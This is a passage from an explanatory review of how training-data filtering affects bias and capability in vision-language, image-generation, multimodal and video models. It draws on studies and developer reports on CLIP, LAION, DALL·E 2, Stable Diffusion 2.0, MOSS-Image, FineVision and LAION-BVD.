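| OpenAI's CLIP data | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.54 |
| LAION | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.54 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.53 |
| YFCC-15M | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.44 |

Architecture and model size had no significant effect. Ghate and colleagues conclude that datasets filtered for high performance tend to produce more biased models, and that filtering with neural networks makes the problem worse.

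The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that training data matter. DFN has the highest estimate, but its interval overlaps with all the others in the table. DataComp's estimate is no higher than CommonPool's, the pool it was selected from.

The measure also combines social bias with harmless associations. Eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, and more accurate models usually had stronger associations on these tests. A filter that only improved a model's general accuracy could therefore raise its apparent bias. A positive result for gender indicates a bias towards women, and the average for age was close to zero. A separate regression on the race, gender and age tests would show more clearly whether DFN models are more socially biased.

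### Tracing gender bias to LAION-400M

A more direct approach is to measure associations in the training data. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) looked for occupational gender stereotypes in a subset of LAION-400M. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in all 376 million image-text pairs still available.

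An object detector found 277 million people. Girrbach and colleagues added a caption and labels for perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity to each of the 200 million who appeared large enough to classify. They trained the classifiers on examples that three vision-language models had mostly labelled the same way. Two people checked 648 images and never found a man labelled as a woman or the reverse, although the classifier sometimes guessed a hidden person's gender from clothing. Race was harder to label, and the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the classifier.

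About 42% of the labelled people were men and 35% were women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Captions with crime-related words were paired with images of men 57% more often than expected from their overall share of the dataset, and with images of people labelled Middle Eastern 206% more often.

To test whether models learn these associations, Girrbach and colleagues used thousands of words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they took images whose captions contain it and that show only women or only men, then calculated the share showing women. They compared this share with whether CLIP places the word closer to pictures of women or men, and with how often Stable Diffusion generates an image of a woman when given the word.

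A linear fit to the data explained 57–71% of the word-to-word variation in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the test images, and 63–64% of the variation in two versions of Stable Diffusion. The fit for CLIP was weaker with another list of words. The results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

These percentages describe differences between words and don't measure the overall strength of the bias. If a model doubled every gender imbalance in its data, the fit would be just as good. The Stable Diffusion models were also trained on other LAION subsets, so the comparison assumes that those subsets have similar gender associations.

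### Separating the filter from everything else

Because LAION released only the pairs that passed its filter, the annotations can't show how much of the imbalance came from the web and how much from the filter. Exclusion amplification in CommonPool makes it plausible that the filter contributed. OpenAI's data and WebLI are entirely private, so researchers sometimes have to use substitutes. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), for example, uses a word's frequency in the language as a proxy for its frequency in the training data, and finds lower accuracy for rarer emotions such as contempt.

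Even when the training data is known, models trained on different datasets may also differ in image resolution, training length and other settings, and a regression can adjust only for the differences it includes. Comparing matched models reduces this problem. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compares models with the same architecture trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en. Girrbach and colleagues cite two other studies that found more bias in models trained on the larger dataset. But LAION also lowered its CLIP-score threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for that dataset, so the two datasets differ in filtering as well as size.

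The result also depends on the test images. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured bias in 29 CLIP models and found that the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars. When they used the models in systems that write captions or answer questions, bias in the CLIP model did not consistently predict bias in the system. A filter that increases bias in CLIP may therefore have little effect on bias in some products built with CLIP.

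Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a dataset's size from the effect of its content. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on 100 billion image-text pairs associated gender with occupation no less strongly than models trained on a random 10 billion. This fits the LAION-400M results, because the share of women among pictures of nurses or sailors is about the same in a random sample as in the full dataset. Filters can change those shares, so they could affect gender associations even when adding more of the same data does not. Testing this would require training the same model on a filtered set and on a random set of equal size, then comparing the change in each word's gender balance with the change in the model's bias.

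## Developers' reports on image generators, video and multimodal language models

OpenAI ran a similar test in 2022, while preparing the image generator DALL·E 2. It trained one model on a filtered dataset and another on the whole dataset, and found that the model trained on filtered data produced more images of men. Other developers have since described damage from their own filters. Their reports cover image generators, video models and multimodal language models (which also take images as input), all of which most of the experiments so far left out. Some reports describe a full ablation, in which a developer trains the same model with and without one component, while others are only a few sentences in a blog post.

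### The filter behind DALL·E 2

To remove graphic violence and sexual content from hundreds of millions of captioned images, OpenAI first trained image classifiers on a few hundred positive and negative examples of each category. To reduce false alarms, people then labelled images that a very sensitive version of the classifier had flagged. To find images the classifier was missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which violent or sexual images they tended to overlook, and searched the whole collection for similar ones to label.

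OpenAI set its filters' thresholds to catch nearly every image that violated its content policy, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. It reasoned that teaching a model more with extra data later is easier than making it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the policy.

To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than of women, while the filtered model generated almost only images of men.

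OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. Since the filters removed only 5% of all images, they must have removed images captioned "woman" at at least about 2.8 times the average rate. The CLIP-score filter in the CommonPool audit favoured captions that mention women, so the direction of the bias depends on the filter.

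The change in the captions looks too small to explain the change in the generated images. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, women's share would have fallen only from 50% to 48%. The filters may have removed far more women in some contexts than in others, or the generator may exaggerate imbalances in its data. OpenAI did not publish counts of the generated images, so outsiders cannot tell how much the filters affected them.

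OpenAI suggested two causes. Web images may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both explanations. Tests by Leu and colleagues support the second, since all three of their classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men.

### Reweighting the filtered data

OpenAI tried to correct the imbalance by giving more weight in training to the kinds of images the filters had made scarcer. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cat images and 75% of the dog images from a dataset split equally between the two. Two thirds of the remaining images show cats, and counting every dog image twice restores the balance.

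A developer can't list every affected category by hand, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of an image *x* is

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. For the cats and dogs, the formula gives these weights:

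| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | P(unfiltered) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Cats | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

A dog therefore counts twice as much as a cat.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's own rule and give every surviving image the same weight, because filtering slightly increases each one's share of the dataset by the same factor. The reweighting would then have no effect. OpenAI used a linear classifier on the vectors of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but not the exact boundary of the filter.

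Applying the weights reduced the fall in the frequency of "woman" from 14% to 1% and turned the 6% fall for "man" into a 1% rise. (OpenAI's post lists the two words in the opposite order here, apparently by mistake.) Most of the other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown bias, but OpenAI again gave no figures for the images.

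Reweighting is only meant to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, in which "a ceo" already referred mostly to men. It also can't bring back what a filter has removed completely. If no photographs of women swimming survived, there would be nothing to weight, and if ten survived, the model would be trained on the same ten very often.

OpenAI later tried to make the outputs more diverse by adding a system-level step, without changing the training data. The step applied to prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

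Deduplicating the same data did less harm than OpenAI had expected. It removed almost a quarter of the images, including near-copies that differed in meaningful ways, such as pictures of one clock showing different times. Yet human raters slightly preferred the model trained on the deduplicated data. Their general preference would not show whether the model had become worse at drawing a particular time on a clock. When tested with 50,000 training captions, the new model never reproduced a training image, whereas its predecessor had done so a few hundred times.

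### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and people

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company wrote that it had removed adult content from the training data using LAION's classifier, and that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, the company loosened the filter to reduce false positives, trained the model further on the newly filtered data, and released it as version 2.1. The company reported that this version rendered anatomy and hands better.

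Stability AI gave no numbers, and it listed more data and more training among the differences between the versions, so the looser filter may not account for all of the improvement. Its explanation is still plausible, because Leu and colleagues found that LAION's classifier wrongly flagged images with people far more often than images without. A strict threshold on such a classifier would remove many harmless portraits and hardly any landscapes, which fits the company's remark that version 2.0 had improved at architecture, wildlife and scenery.

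Users also complained about artistic styles. The Decoder reported that some believed Stability AI had removed artists' works from the training data, because prompts naming a popular artist no longer had the same effect. The company denied this. According to Fortune (2022), founder Emad Mostaque said that data cleaning had caused the loss of adult content but that the other changes came from how the model encodes data. Version 2 used a new text encoder, which could have weakened the link between an artist's name and a style even if every picture was still in the dataset. Users were right that the outputs had changed, but they couldn't determine the cause from the outputs alone.

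### How extra filters damaged text rendering in MOSS-Image

The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a more recent failure. It describes an image generator that specialises in posters, infographics and other text-heavy images. Before building it, the developers tested whether to filter their data further. They started with 1.18 billion images from Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, after removing duplicates and adding machine-written captions. They then applied seven extra rules, which 513 million images (43%) passed.

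None of the rules refers to text, but several could remove images that contain it. The right-hand column of this table is an inference, because the report does not include counts of what each rule removed.

| An image passes if | Images with text that could fail |
|---|---|
| Both sides are at least 192 pixels | Small banners and buttons |
| Its width is between 0.33 and 3 times its height | Long banners, tall infographics |
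| Its entropy is at least 4 | Text on a plain background |
| Its brightness is at least 0.1 and below 0.9 | Documents and white slides |
| Its saturation is below 0.8 | Posters and logos in strong colours |
| Watermarks cover less than a tenth of it | Pictures with lettering that the detector mistakes for a watermark |
| Its "natural score" is at least 0.2 | Graphics and screenshots, if the score favours photographs |

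The entropy and brightness rules look especially harmful. Entropy usually measures how widely an image's pixel values are spread, from 0 for a single colour to 8 for an even spread over 256 levels. A page with 95% pure white pixels and 5% pure black has an entropy of about 0.3 and a brightness of 0.95, so it would fail both rules. Blurred edges raise the entropy of real pages somewhat, but a clean page of text would still tend to score far below a photograph.

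The team trained the same small generator on each dataset for 1.6 million steps.

| Measure | Without the extra filters | With them |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench (following detailed prompts) | 82.420 | 82.411 |
| GenEval (objects, colours and positions) | 0.6484 | 0.6244 |
| OneIG (overall) | 0.4363 | 0.3482 |
| OneIG, text rendering only | 0.5243 | 0.1180 |
| Distance from real images (lower is better) | 2.4126 | 3.2184 |

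The text-rendering score fell sharply, while the DPG-Bench score did not change. Elsewhere in the report, the team calculates the overall OneIG score by averaging five parts, including text. If it did so here, text accounts for 0.081 of the 0.088 drop. A developer who tested only on DPG-Bench would have concluded that the filters did no harm and saved more than half the data.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. It shows the Fréchet distance, combined across six encoders, which compares the average and spread of image vectors in two collections. The filtered model did worse on this measure at all 32 checkpoints. But a model trained on filtered images learns to produce similar images, so its output can move away from the reference collection even if every picture looks good. The MOSS-Image team warns that the measure may be unfair when training datasets differ, and treats the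 results only as a sign of the trend.

For the final model, the developers kept images with watermarks, blur or compression damage and described these faults in the captions. The model can then learn what a watermark is without adding one to every picture. It renders long texts well, but it is much larger and has a different training recipe, so its success is not evidence that describing faults works better than filtering them out.

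### What a single developer's ablation can show

A developer can run comparisons that outsiders can't, because it has the images it discarded as well as the ones it kept. When two models share an architecture and a training schedule, as in the MOSS-Image test, a large difference between them probably comes from the data. One such result is enough to show that simple image-quality rules can do harm.

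The comparison is much weaker evidence about the cause. The seven rules were applied together, so one may have done nearly all the damage while the other six were useful. The experiment also lacked a control model trained on a random subset of 513 million images. At 1,024 images per step, the unfiltered model went through its data 1.4 times and the filtered one 3.2 times. That much repetition seems unlikely to destroy one skill without changing the DPG-Bench score, but the control would have settled the question.

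The differences could also be due to chance, because the team trained only one model on each dataset. The 32 checkpoints come from the same two runs, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. A drop from 0.52 to 0.12 in text rendering is almost certainly too large to be chance, but a drop of 0.02 on GenEval could easily be.

Results from one developer may also not apply to another. For example, most of MOSS-Image's training examples had machine-written captions, which reduces the need to filter out mismatched alt-text. Developers also choose what to publish, and a company that keeps its filters has little reason to report a test in which they made no difference, so we can't infer from published failures how often filters fail.

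### Quality ratings for multimodal language models

Developers usually train multimodal language models in two stages, first on image-text pairs and then on instruction data, which consists of questions and answers about images. The first stage may matter less for these models' final scores than image-text training does for CLIP's, since PaliGemma gained almost nothing from Wang and colleagues' larger datasets. Filtering the instruction data is a separate problem because most of it comes from existing research datasets rather than the open web.

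In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 public datasets into 24 million instruction examples. They had two AI models rate every question and answer from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance, how much the question depends on seeing the image, and how well the image fits the question. They then trained a 460-million-parameter model on the examples that scored above various thresholds and averaged its results over 11 benchmarks. Training on the full dataset generally worked at least as well as training on any filtered version, including those that required high scores on all four ratings.

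The ratings may explain this result. On formatting, 97% of the answers scored 4 or 5, so that threshold removed little. The two ratings about images mostly separated one kind of task from another. Questions about charts fit their images well but scored lower on needing the image, while general questions about photographs showed the reverse. Mathematics scored lower on all four ratings. Requiring high scores on all of them would therefore remove much of the mathematics, and several of the benchmarks test charts, documents and science diagrams.

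Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that their own ratings make poor filters. They make no claim about other ways of measuring quality, and they cite three projects that gained from selecting data by other methods.

They also compared the diversity of their images with that of three earlier collections. Their first measure, effective rank, is equivalent to the Vendi score. The second, the participation ratio, uses the same eigenvalues:

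$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Squaring makes the largest eigenvalues count for more, so the ratio falls faster than the Vendi score when a few kinds of image dominate.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 | 268 | 87 | 35.9% |
| The Cauldron | 2.0 | 324 | 129 | 38.9% |
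| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 | 360 | 153 | 44.6% |
| FineVision | 17.3 | 359 | 183 | 49.6% |

Accuracy rises with the participation ratio, as we would expect if balance helps. But there are only four datasets, they cover different tasks, and the two with the highest accuracy are also the largest.

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition like DataComp for multimodal language models, with 160 datasets and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It reports that changing the proportions of different data improved performance significantly at scale, but filtering did not. *20/20 Vision Language Models*, from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports gains from curating instruction data, but its pipeline combines filtering with deduplication and newly generated examples, so the gains could come from any of the three.

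### Video frames as training images

Video contains moments that people rarely upload as stills, such as someone halfway through opening a door. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) present the LAION Big Video Dataset, for which they downloaded 80 million videos totalling 13.5 million hours, almost all from YouTube. They extracted 300 million frames at scene changes and captioned them automatically. The Fréchet distance between the frames and Re-LAION's web images was 33.92, compared with 0.16 between two random samples of Re-LAION. The frames therefore clearly differ from web images, but the distance does not show which collection is more diverse.

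The team then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models on frames and on web images, with 128 million samples seen. For COCO, the table shows how often the right image was among a model's top five.

| Training data | ImageNet | COCO, finding the image | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION, original captions | 35% | 38% | 24% |
| DataComp-1B, original captions | 40% | 37% | 29% |
| DataComp-1B, machine-written captions | 23% | – | – |
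| Video frames, machine-written captions | 19% | 48% | 11% |

The video frames score far below DataComp-1B on ImageNet, mostly because of their captions (third row). Rewriting DataComp-1B's captions lowered its score by 17 points, and replacing its images with video frames lowered it by only four more. Short automatic captions probably use "dog" where a web page would name the breed. They also resemble COCO's descriptive sentences, which may explain much of the frames' advantage on COCO.

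### How little is known about filters for video and audio

Hochlehnert and colleagues filtered their video clips only lightly, mainly by removing very short or long videos and clips without motion. A model trained on 10 million of these clips beat one trained on 10 million heavily filtered clips from InternVid, an earlier collection, by 2.1 points on average. The collections also differ in their videos and captions, so the lighter filtering may not explain the gap.

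The same paper reproduces earlier results from InternVid's developers. These results compare clips from a single collection and favour the filter. Kinetics-400 tests whether a model recognises human actions, and the other two tests measure whether it can find the video that matches a description.

| Training clips from InternVid | Kinetics-400 | MSR-VTT | MSVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 56.7% | 36.4% | 45.2% |
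| 50 million | 57.2% | 39.7% | 46.5% |
| 10 million, heavily filtered | 64.8% | 42.4% | 49.1% |

Training on the filtered clips gave better results than training on five times as many clips that had been filtered less. None of these tests measures how well a model handles different languages, regions or income levels.

Developers of video generators filter heavily, often with tools designed for still images. *VideoWeave* (2026) applies the LAION aesthetic predictor, whose preferences Taylor and colleagues audited, and also removes videos with text, logos or watermarks. If the MOSS-Image result carries over to video, removing videos with text could weaken a model's ability to render text. *ContentV* (2025) says that the predictor is strongly biased towards high colour contrast and suits video poorly, so its developers trained a replacement on video. *JoyAI-Video-Edit* (2026) notes that aesthetic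 filtering may favour static videos and adds a filter that keeps clips with stable, meaningful movement. This bias is plausible because fast movement often blurs individual frames. *ContentV* and *JoyAI-Video-Edit* give these biases as reasons for their design choices but do not measure them.

The bias could also grow during training. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes reapplying aesthetic and motion filters at each stage, with stricter cut-offs as the resolution rises. Any preference in the scores is then likely to be strongest in the data used last. Pouget and colleagues found that this data has a large influence on the finished model.

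Controlled evidence on video data comes mostly from artificial examples. For *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated videos of coloured letters moving across a black background, so they knew exactly what each video contained. A model trained only on one-letter videos gave the letter the right colour 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 31% on two-letter videos. A model trained only on three-letter videos scored 38% on one-letter videos. With the same total amount of data, a model trained on an equal mix of one-, two- and three-letter videos matched or beat each of the models trained on a single kind, even on the kind that model was trained on. This supports keeping a varied mix, but the videos have no long tail of rare subjects and no mismatched web captions, so the experiment is weak evidence about which real videos a filter should keep.

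The 2023 Stable Video Diffusion paper, which Zheng and colleagues describe as the most comprehensive study of video data curation so far, found that careful filtering was decisive for quality. With the fullest study now three years old, there is little basis for general conclusions, especially about diversity.

There is even less evidence on audio. Hochlehnert and colleagues trained models to match sounds with descriptions, using 10 million lightly filtered clips from their videos. The largest model averaged 46.8%, compared with 44.8% for one trained on an existing audio collection and 56.6% for one trained on that collection plus AudioSet, a carefully curated set of sounds. The gain from adding AudioSet suggests that curation can help a great deal, but the experiment compared different sources, not the same audio with and without a filter.
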